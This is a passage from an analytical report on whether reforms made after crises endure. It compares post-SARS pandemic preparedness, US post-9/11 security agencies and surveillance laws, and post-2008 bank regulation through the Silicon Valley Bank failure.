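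South Korea also complicates the comparison. If countries are grouped by SARS cases, it counts as having SARS experience, although it learned most of what it used in 2020 from MERS. If they are grouped by SARS deaths, it counts as having no SARS experience, and its quick response makes the gap between the groups look smaller.

State capacity is harder to rule out. Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore are rich, have capable civil services and would probably have handled a new virus better than most places even without the 2003 SARS outbreak. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tries to allow for this by comparing weekly cases and deaths in 99 countries up to the end of 2020 with 21 characteristics that were fixed before the pandemic, including income, trust in government, the strength of the legal system, hospital beds and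 the number of SARS cases. Countries with more SARS cases in 2003 tended to have fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths, even with the other factors in the model. SARS experience ranked third among the 21 in explaining differences in case numbers, after population and tourism. Chang and colleagues say that this is correlation rather than causation. Ru and colleagues also thank one of the study's authors for comments on their own paper, so the check is not entirely independent.

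Countries evidently did not need to have had a serious SARS outbreak to respond well to COVID-19. New Zealand had one SARS case in 2003 and Australia six, neither had a death, and both kept COVID-19 to very low levels in 2020. APF Canada's *First Responders* (2022), a report by a Canadian foundation on seven Asia-Pacific economies, nevertheless calls reforms after past outbreaks the "most definitive factor" in places such as Taiwan and South Korea. Its researchers chose the seven because they had few cases and deaths, so the report, like Balleisen and colleagues' collection of crises that led to regulation, covers only cases selected by their outcome.

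A past outbreak may also matter more because people remember it than because it led to reform. Google searches measure public attention, and the finding on compliance also concerns ordinary people. Tan and colleagues say that SARS left Taiwan with a habit of wearing face masks. Citizens who are already frightened can help a government a lot, even if its own plans are mediocre. The available statistics can't separate this effect from that of better laws and agencies, since the places with the most frightening outbreaks were mostly the ones that reformed.

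### Canada, Wuhan and the dormitories

Canada is the clearest counterexample. It had more SARS deaths than Taiwan or Singapore, according to WHO figures, and created a national Public Health Agency in 2004. In March 2021 its Auditor General concluded that the agency had not been adequately prepared for COVID-19. By the end of 2020 Canada had recorded 584,409 cases and 15,762 deaths, and the early deaths were concentrated among residents of long-term care homes.

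APF Canada offers two explanations. SARS had been largely confined to health-care facilities, so it gave the government little practice at a response involving the whole of society, and the capacity Canada built after SARS "languished" as attention moved elsewhere. Canada seems to have both learned a narrow lesson and neglected it. After the influenza pandemic of 2009, a Senate report warned that the country needed more epidemiologists, better sharing of surveillance data and more exercises. The foundation's report deserves some credit for candour, because a grant programme of the agency it criticises paid for it.

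However, David Naylor, a Canadian expert on pandemic control cited by Ru and colleagues, said that Canada's response had benefited vastly from SARS. He may be right if Canada is compared with the United States, which started poorly despite a great deal of planning before 2020, but Canada did badly by East Asian standards.

In Wuhan the problem was the first few weeks. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) dates the first patient's illness to 8 December 2019. On 30 December a doctor, Li Wenliang, warned colleagues about a SARS-like virus, and the police later reprimanded him. The city announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December. According to APF Canada, there was evidence of transmission between people by 2 January, but officials did not confirm it publicly until 20 January. Reporting of the disease became compulsory the same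 day, 43 days after the first patient fell ill. The two-hour rule was of limited use until then, because officials first had to decide that the new disease belonged on the list.

This was still a large improvement on 2003. The first public notice of SARS took 86 days in Guangdong and 138 days nationally, against 23 days for COVID-19. National rules for diagnosis took 149 days in 2003 and 38 days in 2020. Li and colleagues, some of whom work in a laboratory of China's National Health Commission, write favourably about the government throughout, but even they concede an initial delay. They attribute it partly to poor coordination between hospitals and public health offices. This explanation leaves out local officials' political reluctance to announce bad news, which a system that records diagnoses faster can't remove.

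The delay did more harm in 2020 than it would have in 2003, because COVID-19 spreads more easily than SARS did and people can pass it on before they have symptoms or without ever having any. Routines designed for SARS, such as checking temperatures at airports, miss many of these people.

Singapore's weak point was the housing of its migrant workers. Its SARS outbreak had been in hospitals, but its first big COVID-19 outbreak began in crowded dormitories in April 2020 and led to a national lockdown from 7 April to 1 June. By March 2021 Singapore had recorded nearly 60,000 cases, almost 90 percent of them among migrant workers in dormitories. Much of the help for the workers came after the outbreak began, when outside organisations brought food and printed cards that translated medical terms. Kim and colleagues, who generally admire the response, acknowledge some trial and error in this phase.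 By August 2022 Singapore had recorded about 1.8 million cases and relatively few deaths, 1,543.

The outbreaks in the dormitories and the Canadian care homes resemble the floods that Kreibich and colleagues studied, where authorities had improved their defences with the previous event in mind. After SARS, hospitals were the obvious place to protect. Either nobody had seen what a respiratory virus would do in a building where hundreds of young men shared rooms, or nobody had made it a priority.

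### Upkeep, and what has happened since 2020

Adoption was the easiest of the four tests of durability. All six governments passed laws or created agencies after SARS or MERS, and most of the new arrangements went into operation. The governments differed in how well they maintained these arrangements and how well the arrangements performed under stress.

Taiwan has the best record on upkeep. It used its command centre for pandemic influenza in 2009, a new strain of bird flu in 2013, dengue fever in 2015 and then COVID-19, so staff had reasons to keep it working. The health ministry ran an influenza preparedness plan from 2005 to 2021 and added a programme for monitoring acute infectious diseases from 2014 to 2019. Wang and colleagues put the annual budget for preventing biological disasters at $22 million, about five times the figure for typhoons. South Korea's infectious-disease budget kept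 growing after the first large increase, and Lee puts the rise over the five years to 2020 at 182 percent. Canada passes the first test, because there was no rollback and its agency still existed when COVID-19 arrived, but it fails the third, which makes it an example of decay.

Mainland China's case is hard to call decay, because its rules were still in force and its reporting system still worked. But its performance failed for a few weeks, when it mattered most to the rest of the world.

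Taiwan performed well until May 2021, when the virus escaped from a quarantine hotel. By the end of June, infections had risen from 1,290 to 14,804 and deaths from 0.5 to 27 per million people. Wang and colleagues blame loose isolation, too little testing and a lack of vaccines. Some of the officials and village representatives they interviewed complained that the epidemic system did not cover the townships. The system for typhoons and earthquakes does cover them. Township staff had to help with investigations and arrange treatment without enough training.

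Hong Kong fared much worse in early 2022, when the Omicron variant killed about 9,000 people after two years of very few deaths. Most of the dead were elderly and not fully vaccinated. The reforms after SARS had focused on detecting and containing a virus, and they worked while containment was possible. But the city had not learned from SARS to vaccinate its old people, because the 2003 outbreak ended within months and there was no vaccine for it.

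Researchers who stopped counting at the end of 2020, as Chang and colleagues did, therefore caught the former SARS countries at their best.

Several of these governments have since reorganised again. South Korea turned its disease-control centre into an independent agency in September 2020, and China created a national disease-control administration in 2021. Singapore opened a separate Communicable Diseases Agency in April 2025, more than two decades after SARS.

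## How much of the post-9/11 security reorganisation has lasted?

The places that reformed after SARS faced a closely related virus seventeen years later. The United States has not suffered a second attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, when hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, so it is harder to judge how well its reforms would work. It is easier to judge whether they have lasted, because most are more than twenty years old and several presidents have had the chance to abolish them.

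Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks. In November 2001 it created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over passenger screening from the airlines' contractors. A year later it voted to merge 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trends in the Timing and Size of DHS Appropriations* (2019), the department officially began on 24 January 2003 and took in most of its staff on 1 March. TSA, which started in the Department of Transportation, moved to DHS that month, according to the spending watchdog OpenTheBooks.

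The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan inquiry, did not publish its report until July 2004. Congress soon acted on two of its 41 recommendations. It created a Director of National Intelligence that December and passed the REAL ID Act, which sets minimum standards for driving licences, in 2005. At the end of 2005 the former commissioners graded progress on all 41 recommendations, giving one A-minus, twelve Bs, nine Cs, twelve Ds, five Fs and two incompletes.

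The intelligence director and REAL ID can more plausibly be called institutional learning than the earlier reforms, because they were based on the 9/11 Commission's investigation of what had gone wrong. But they have fared worse than TSA and DHS, which Congress set up before the commission started work and which have been much better at keeping their money and staff.

### Staff and money at Homeland Security

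Congress gave DHS $28.0 billion for fiscal year 2004 and $51.5 billion for 2019, an increase of 37 percent after inflation. These figures exclude the Disaster Relief Fund, which varies with the hurricane season. For 2027 the administration requested about $71 billion, excluding major disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), though this figure is calculated slightly differently from the earlier ones.

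The later report also gives the number of civilian employees at the end of each fiscal year (September) and at the end of March 2026. ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which did not exist in 2016.

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS total | 191,644 | 210,860 | 227,566 | 230,497 | 227,846 |
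| TSA | 59,853 | 60,567 | 64,433 | 65,629 | 62,144 |
| ICE | 19,223 | 20,747 | 20,606 | 22,799 | 30,102 |
| CISA | – | 2,102 | 3,395 | 3,178 | 2,285 |

DHS's total staff has barely changed since 2024, but its priorities have. In the six months to March 2026, ICE's staff grew by almost a third, while TSA's shrank by 5 percent and CISA's by 28 percent. A 2025 budget law gave DHS $191 billion on top of its annual funding, most of it available until 2029, and nearly three-quarters went to ICE and Customs and Border Protection. This isn't a complete departure from the original idea, since immigration control was part of DHS from the start and the hijackers had exploited weaknesses in the visa system. But Congress created DHS to prevent terrorism, and most of the new money is for other purposes.

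Sometimes an office closes but its work continues elsewhere. In its 2026 budget, Congress broke up the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction. It moved radiation detection to the border agency and a programme that helps cities detect nuclear material to FEMA, which DHS had absorbed in 2003. The office's staff had already fallen from 249 in 2022 to 137 in March 2026, so the agencies that took over its work probably inherited less capability than it once had.

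CISA dates from 2018, but it took over a job DHS had done since its founding, protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December. Roughly 1,000 people had left by early June, according to Geller (2025) in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*. The White House accused the agency of taking part in censorship, a reference to its work on misinformation, and said the cuts would return it to its core work of defending federal networks and infrastructure. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports that the 2027 budget proposal would remove around 900 more jobs.

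CISA's staff losses were a deliberate rollback, which the same administration has since partly reversed. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said he wanted to recruit about 600 people. In September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for security clearances, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more, with the usual hiring limits waived, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). Even 600 recruits on top of the March figure would leave CISA several hundred people short of its January 2025 staffing, and new recruits don't bring the experience of the people who left.

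### Airport screening

TSA easily passes the tests of adoption and execution, since federal officers were screening passengers across the country within about a year. It also passes the test of upkeep, since it had $9.0 billion in 2022, according to TSA (2023), and Congress gave it $11.5 billion for 2026.

Opponents have tried several ways of shrinking the TSA. In March 2025 Senator Mike Lee introduced an Abolish TSA Act that would have privatised screening nationwide within three years, but the bill never advanced (Islands, *These 3 Major US Airports Are Ditching TSA For Private Security*, 2026). The administration's 2027 budget would cut 8,385 positions, according to the Washington Examiner's *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget*. Using private screeners at all the smaller airports would account for 4,528 of those cuts, and no longer guarding the exit lanes would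 account for another 836.

TSA also offered airports a scheme called Gold+, under which contractors would have run the checkpoints and supplied the equipment. Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines signed up, mainly because of government shutdowns. When Congress fails to pass a budget, federal screeners have to work without pay, and many stop turning up. DHS funding lapsed on 14 February 2026, and Congress did not pass most of the department's annual budget until 30 April. Private screeners were still paid and kept coming to work, according to Afar's *TSA’s Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled*.

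The plan collapsed in August. The screeners' union sued for documents, and Tampa, where about 800 workers would have had to join the contractor, retire or move, pulled out after its own review. TSA's new administrator dropped Gold+ the day Tampa withdrew, but he still wants more private involvement through an older programme that already covers 20 airports, according to Federal News Network's *TSA to replace ‘Gold+’ in privatization push* (2026).

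Critics such as Wimbish (2026), in *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past*, seem to overstate the case when they describe privatisation as a return to the arrangements before 9/11. In the older programme, contractors follow TSA's procedures under federal supervision, and San Francisco has worked this way for about twenty years. Before 2001 the airlines were in charge of screening and had a strong incentive to keep its costs down. The common federal standard was arguably a more important reform than the federal workforce, and it could survive even if contractors replaced most federal screeners.

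Airline passengers pay a security fee on their tickets, but Congress uses part of it to reduce the federal deficit. The proposed 2027 budget would give TSA another $1.68 billion by letting it keep the full fee, but similar proposals from this and earlier administrations have failed.

### The intelligence director's office

The 9/11 Commission found that the intelligence agencies had not combined what each of them knew about the plot. It recommended giving one official authority over all of them, including their budgets. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence, but it also protected the existing powers of the cabinet departments, especially the Pentagon, which controls most of the intelligence budget. The director therefore had to coordinate agencies that mostly answered to someone else, and four people held the job in its first six years.

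Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies the intelligence agencies, argues in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt to terrorism in the decade before the attacks. She counted 340 recommendations for improving US intelligence in the reports of commissions, government reviews and think tanks between 1991 and 2001. The government fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268. Zegart gives three reasons. Organisations resist changing their own routines, politicians gain little from reforming agencies that voters rarely think about, and American government spreads power so widely that opponents can block reform at many points. The attacks gave politicians more reason to pursue reform for a year or two but left the other two obstacles in place.

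On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly and passengers overpowered him. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him weeks earlier, and the National Security Agency had relevant intercepts. The Senate Intelligence Committee later listed fourteen points at which the system had failed, several of them at the National Counterterrorism Center, the part of the director's office responsible for combining such information. On this evidence, the coordination the commission wanted was still weak five years after the reform.

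The office has since shrunk a great deal. In August 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut it by more than 40 percent and save $700 million a year. After she left in 2026, President Trump, who had said the office was unnecessary or too big, made Bill Pulte, the head of a housing agency, acting director. Pulte began in June by firing six people and sending 45 back to the agencies that had lent them (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). On 28 July, hours before the Senate voted on his successor, he announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth round of terminations (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

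His successor, Jay Clayton, is now undoing some of this. He wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies and has removed a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files, according to a New York Times report relayed in the Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*. Interfax's Russian-language summary of the same report, *NYT сообщила о реформах в Нацразведке США для восстановления традиционных функций*, adds that he has resumed the operational briefings to Congress that stopped under Gabbard. In November he was asking some former staff to come back, mostly people on loan from other agencies, according to an NBC News report relayed in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026).

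Most of this comes from unnamed officials, who may have held grudges. But if it is roughly right, the office still existed in law but had stopped doing part of its job. Anyone who checked only whether the 2004 law was still in force would have missed this.

### Surveillance powers that expire

Congress was nervous about parts of the PATRIOT Act in 2001, so it gave sixteen of the most contested provisions an expiry date. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The other two, along with a related power from 2004, had to be renewed repeatedly. These three powers let investigators obtain business records, keep wiretapping a suspect who switched phones, and watch a foreign suspect with no known link to a terrorist group. All three expired in March 2020, a few days after the House passed a renewal bill. The Senate passed a different version in May, but the two chambers never agreed on a final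 bill. Investigators can still use the powers for cases that began before the expiry. Most of the rest of the act is still law.

The public learned in 2013 that the National Security Agency had used the business-records power to collect records of practically all Americans' phone calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that grew out of a 9/11 Commission recommendation, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which this collection made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Ending it is one of the better examples of learning in this history, though Congress was correcting one of its own reforms. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

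Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, gave a legal basis to some of the surveillance that President Bush had secretly ordered after the attacks. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their communications with Americans. It expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that collection continues because a secret court authorised it in March for another year.

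The same ruling reportedly found serious problems with how analysts searched for Americans' messages. The government was supposed to publish it or a summary by mid-September but had not by late October. The Justice Department's inspector general put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.6 percent for the year to April 2025, but also found that the FBI office that audited the searches was short-staffed and that the bureau was merging it into another division. The audits, a safeguard on these searches, appear to be starting to weaken.

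By late November, Congress still had not renewed Section 702. In April the House passed an extension to 2029, with stricter checks on searches of Americans' information and an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, but in June the Senate refused to take it up. Senator Mark Warner thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the existing court orders run out on 17 March 2027, and that Clayton told a hearing the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection so far. Clayton still wants a quick renewal, because communications companies might otherwise start refusing to cooperate. More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose including renewal in the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They want a separate debate on whether searches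 for Americans' messages should require a warrant.

Expiry dates are a sensible way to make legislators reconsider powers they granted in a panic, but anyone can use the deadline to bargain over something else. Democrats refused to back the June extension while Pulte was acting director, and Trump has since said he will support renewal only together with his elections bill, though neither position has much to do with whether the surveillance works.

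### What came late or never came

The REAL ID Act was supposed to take effect in 2008. Many states objected to the cost and to what they saw as a national identity card, and the government repeatedly postponed it, until May 2025. Even then, TSA let people without a compliant document through with a warning and extra screening. Since February 2026 they have had to pay $45, which covers ten days of travel, and the fee still applied in mid-November, according to Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026).

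Khaleej Times' *Flying without real ID* (2026) reports that a TSA official told Congress about 94 percent of travellers now comply with REAL ID. At 2.5 million passengers a day, about 150,000 do not. Biometric Update's *TSA says new ConfirmID system boosts REAL ID use at airports* gives a TSA range of 95 to 99 percent. By these figures, REAL ID has largely been put into practice, though seventeen years late.

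The security value of the REAL ID Act is doubtful. The 9/11 Commission wanted to make it harder to get identification by fraud, because all but one of the hijackers had acquired some form of American identification. But under the new rules a passport from any country is enough to board a domestic flight, and the hijackers had used passports to enter the United States. The law might have made their lives in the country more difficult, but it would probably not have kept them off the planes.

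Congress mostly ignored the commission's recommendation to reform congressional oversight. The commission called oversight of intelligence dysfunctional and found that DHS leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended a single main committee for homeland security in each chamber. For intelligence, it recommended either one joint committee or one committee in each chamber with power over both policy and spending. Each chamber now has a committee with homeland security in its name, but older committees kept much of their jurisdiction. The Senate's commerce committee still oversees TSA, for example. Neither chamber has given its intelligence committee the power over spending that the commission wanted. The obvious explanation is that the change needed the approval of committee chairs who would have lost power.

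### Did any of it make Americans safer?

In 2015 a leaked summary of tests by the DHS inspector general showed that TSA screeners had missed mock explosives or banned weapons in 67 of 70 attempts. Press reports put the failure rate in another round of tests in 2017 near 80 percent. These results are very poor, but they don't prove that TSA is worse than the private screeners it replaced. Before 2001, government auditors reported that private screeners had missed about 20 percent of test objects in 1987 and did worse as the tests became more realistic. The 2015 results aren't comparable with those earlier ones because the 2015 testers knew how the system worked and were trying hard to beat it.

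Screening might still deter terrorists, because even one with a good chance of getting through can't be sure of it and may give up or choose an easier target. Some of the benefit disappears if the attack just moves to a train station or a concert.

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart assessed whether the spending as a whole was worth it. By then the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks. They generously assumed that the extra measures reduced the risk by 45 percentage points, on top of the 50 percent reduction from older measures. If an attack would do $100 million of damage, about what they thought the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 might have done, the extra measures would save $45 million per attack. The spending would then break even only if there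 would otherwise be 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

The spending is not justified even if the attacks it prevents are larger. If an attack like 9/11 costs $200 billion, the spending would have to prevent nearly one a year to break even.

The best reply is that the cost of an attack should include the country's reaction to it. The 9/11 attacks led the United States into long wars that cost trillions of dollars. Suppose that another such attack would provoke a reaction costing $5 trillion in all. The extra security spending would then break even if it faced one attempt every thirty years, which is not absurd. Mueller and Stewart would answer that the government should stop overreacting, and they argue that restrained responses to terrorism have often been politically acceptable. That may be good advice, but a budget has to allow for how the government actually behaves.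 Their comparisons of individual measures are more convincing. For example, reinforced cockpit doors are cheap and look like good value in their analysis, but armed marshals on flights do not look like good value.

The absence of a second attack on the scale of 9/11, which defenders of the reforms usually cite, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no such attack had happened before 2001 either. If attacks on that scale happened at random once every fifty years on average, a 25-year period without one would occur about 60 percent of the time even if the reforms did nothing. The US military campaign against al-Qaeda, reinforced cockpit doors, and passengers who now fight back could also each explain part of the absence.

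Evidence about particular plots is more useful. The same oversight board that found no benefit from the phone records programme concluded in 2014 that Section 702 had been valuable, and counted about thirty cases in which Section 702 surveillance had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. The agencies supplied those cases and the details are mostly secret, so outsiders can't check how serious the plots were. But the board's criticism of the phone records programme makes its favourable finding on Section 702 more credible.

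### Why they are hard to remove

No politician wants to have cut airport security the year before a bombing. The opposite mistake, paying for useless security for twenty years, costs much more in total but has no identifiable victims. Officials know this, and when Nguyen McNeill (2026), then TSA's deputy administrator, asked Congress for reliable funding in February, she reminded it why the agency had been founded.

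The reforms also gave some groups a reason to defend them. TSA has tens of thousands of unionised officers, and DHS grants go to police and fire departments in every state. For 2026 the administration asked to cut grants for high-risk cities from $553.5 million to $415.5 million, but Congress raised them to $584 million. The administration has requested $415.5 million again for 2027. The commission complained that oversight of DHS was scattered across many congressional committees, but this probably also helps preserve the reforms, since each committee has its own part of the department to defend.

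How long these changes last also depends heavily on what happens when Congress does nothing. TSA, DHS and the intelligence director exist under permanent laws, so they stay unless majorities in both chambers, and usually the president, agree to abolish them. The surveillance powers with expiry dates lapse unless Congress renews them, and deadlock ended three of them in 2020 and Section 702 in 2026. Similarly, officials were able to close FEMA's Project Impact easily because Congress had never required the programme.

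Even when the law behind an agency is permanent, presidents can strip the agency of staff through buyouts, transfers and firings, as happened at CISA and the intelligence director's office. The administration has begun hiring people back at both. Airports have to screen passengers every day, and nobody serious proposes to stop, so the fight over TSA is about who employs the screeners. Hardly anyone outside government would notice worse intelligence coordination until something went wrong, so the director's office can't count on similar public pressure to protect it.

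## Did the financial rules written after 2008 hold?

It is easier to check whether the financial rules written after 2008 have lasted and worked than to check the same for the security reforms of the 2000s, which have not had to stop another plot on the scale of 11 September. Banks have been through two episodes of severe stress since the financial crisis, in 2020 and 2023, and regulators regularly publish figures on how strong the banks are.

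Before the 2008 crisis, American lenders gave mortgages to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising, and banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world. When prices fell, nobody could tell which institutions would bear the losses. Many had bought their holdings with overnight loans, which their lenders stopped renewing. *Key Implications of the Dodd-Frank Act for Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Seligman, 2011) describes an emergency that began in the housing and credit markets and brought down leading investment banks, commercial banks and insurers. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion to prop up the financial system.

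### How losses use up a bank's capital

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. The bank has to repay its depositors and lenders whatever happens, so the owners' capital absorbs losses first. Suppose two banks each own $100 of loans and bonds and lose $4 when borrowers default.

| | Bank with little capital | Bank with more capital |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the loss | $100 | $100 |
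| Debts | $97 | $90 |
| Capital before the loss | $3 | $10 |
| Assets after the loss | $96 | $96 |
| Capital after the loss | −$1 | $6 |

A bank with $3 of capital and $100 of assets becomes insolvent if it loses more than $3, while a bank with more capital could survive the same loss. Even a $1 loss would leave the first bank with $2 of capital against $99 of assets, and it would have to sell about a third of its assets to get back to a ratio of 3 percent. If many banks do this at once, prices fall and the sales cause new losses at other banks. In 2007, some big investment banks had about $30 of assets for every dollar of capital, which is close to the first bank's ratio.

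A capital requirement sets a minimum ratio of capital to assets. Regulators usually weight the assets by risk, so that an ordinary business loan counts in full and an American government bond counts as zero. A bank with $5 of capital, $50 of business loans and $50 of government bonds has a ratio of 10 percent. Regulators also use a cruder requirement, the leverage ratio, as a backstop. It ignores the weights, so the same bank's leverage ratio is 5 percent.

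A liquidity requirement addresses runs by making a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals regulators would expect in a very bad month. In a stress test, the regulator estimates what each bank would lose over about two years in a hypothetical deep recession and checks whether enough capital would remain.

### What governments changed

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. The act required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to apply stricter rules to banks with more than $50 billion in assets and to stress-test them every year. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other financial products. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency of this kind in 2007, so the idea was already developed when the crisis gave Congress an opportunity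 to adopt it.

In the same year an international committee of central bankers and supervisors in Basel agreed on new standards known as Basel III. The old rules had effectively required banks to hold common equity, the best kind of capital, equal to only 2 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Basel III raised this to 4.5 percent plus a buffer of 2.5 percent, with more on top for the largest banks. It also introduced international liquidity and leverage requirements.

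These changes greatly increased bank capital. By the Fed's count, the biggest American banks' common equity rose from 5.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5 percent in early 2017, and it was still around 13 percent in the mid-2020s. The 2009 figure followed a year of heavy losses, which exaggerates the increase, but the later figures use a stricter definition of capital, which understates it.

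Stress testing began before Dodd-Frank. In 2009 the Fed tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, which helped persuade investors that the others were sound. Coffee (2018), a law professor at Columbia University, thought that the stress tests may have been the most useful part of Dodd-Frank and that their rollback was predictable.

### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

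In May 2018, with votes from both parties, Congress raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Fed could still apply some of the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it loosened those too. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank in California, had asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed no systemic risk.

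His bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as technology start-ups deposited money from investors. It put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 percent of its face value once new bonds pay 4 percent. The Fed raised rates sharply in 2022, and by the end of that year the bank's unrealised losses exceeded its capital.

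ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* gives the figures for the run. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave early. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed it on 10 March. Two days later they closed Signature Bank in New York and guaranteed even the uninsured deposits at both banks, because they feared the panic would spread.

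Like the flood defences that Kreibich and colleagues studied, the post-crisis rules were designed with the last disaster in mind. They mainly addressed losses on loans that borrowers don't repay, and Silicon Valley Bank had few of those. Risk weights treated its bonds as safe or nearly safe. Its reported capital ratio was about 12 percent ten weeks before it failed, close to the average for the biggest banks. Basel III left the danger of rising interest rates mostly to supervisors' judgement, and the Fed's main stress-test scenario for 2022 assumed that rates would fall, as they do in most recessions.

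### Managers, supervisors or the law?

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review, and the first cause he listed was that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage its risks. His staff found that managers had dropped hedges against rising interest rates and had changed the assumptions in the bank's models when those models showed too much risk. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

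The review criticized supervisors nearly as harshly. They had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and they did too little to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The dispute is mostly about the 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 rules. Barr's staff concluded that these changes had reduced the bank's capital and liquidity requirements, but conceded that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). They estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Those shortfalls would probably have forced managers to act earlier,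 but the older rules would not have stopped the run once it began. The liquidity rule assumes that at most 40 percent of ordinary uninsured business deposits leave within a month, and this bank was about to lose around 85 percent of its deposits in two days.

The older capital rules would have helped even less. They would have made the bank subtract about $1.9 billion of losses from its capital, but neither the old rules nor the new ones counted a further $15 billion or so of losses on bonds that the bank said it would keep until they matured.

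Barr's staff also blamed a change of attitude under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Supervisors told them they had been pressed to reduce the burden on banks and to have stronger proof before criticising one. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called these the review's most interesting and most nebulous conclusions. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors, but names inflation and the Fed's rate rises as the third cause instead of the 2018 law. Rising rates were certainly necessary for the failure, but every other American bank faced the same rates and nearly all survived, so rates do little to explain why Silicon Valley Bank failed.

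Michelle Bowman, who now has Barr's job, had been calling for an outside review since 2023. She announced its first findings in September 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. The consultancy Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay to unclear authority and a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), the review found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delay. Senator Warren, who had objected to Starling's connections with Quarles, said the review appeared to "rewrite history".

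Each review suited the views of the official who presented it. Barr wanted tighter rules, and Bowman had voted for the 2019 loosening. The Fed has not published Starling's full report. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier official reviews, so that instalment contains little new evidence.

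The two reviews disagree less than the politicians do. Starling's finding concerns why supervisors were slow and doesn't settle whether lower requirements had made the bank weaker. If staff were afraid to act without certainty, pressure for a higher standard of proof would have made them more hesitant, even if their hesitancy predated Quarles. The bank's managers probably deserve most of the blame, and the supervisors, who already had enough power to intervene, deserve most of the rest. The 2018 law made the failure somewhat more likely and allowed problems to go unaddressed for longer.

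### Loosening after the failure

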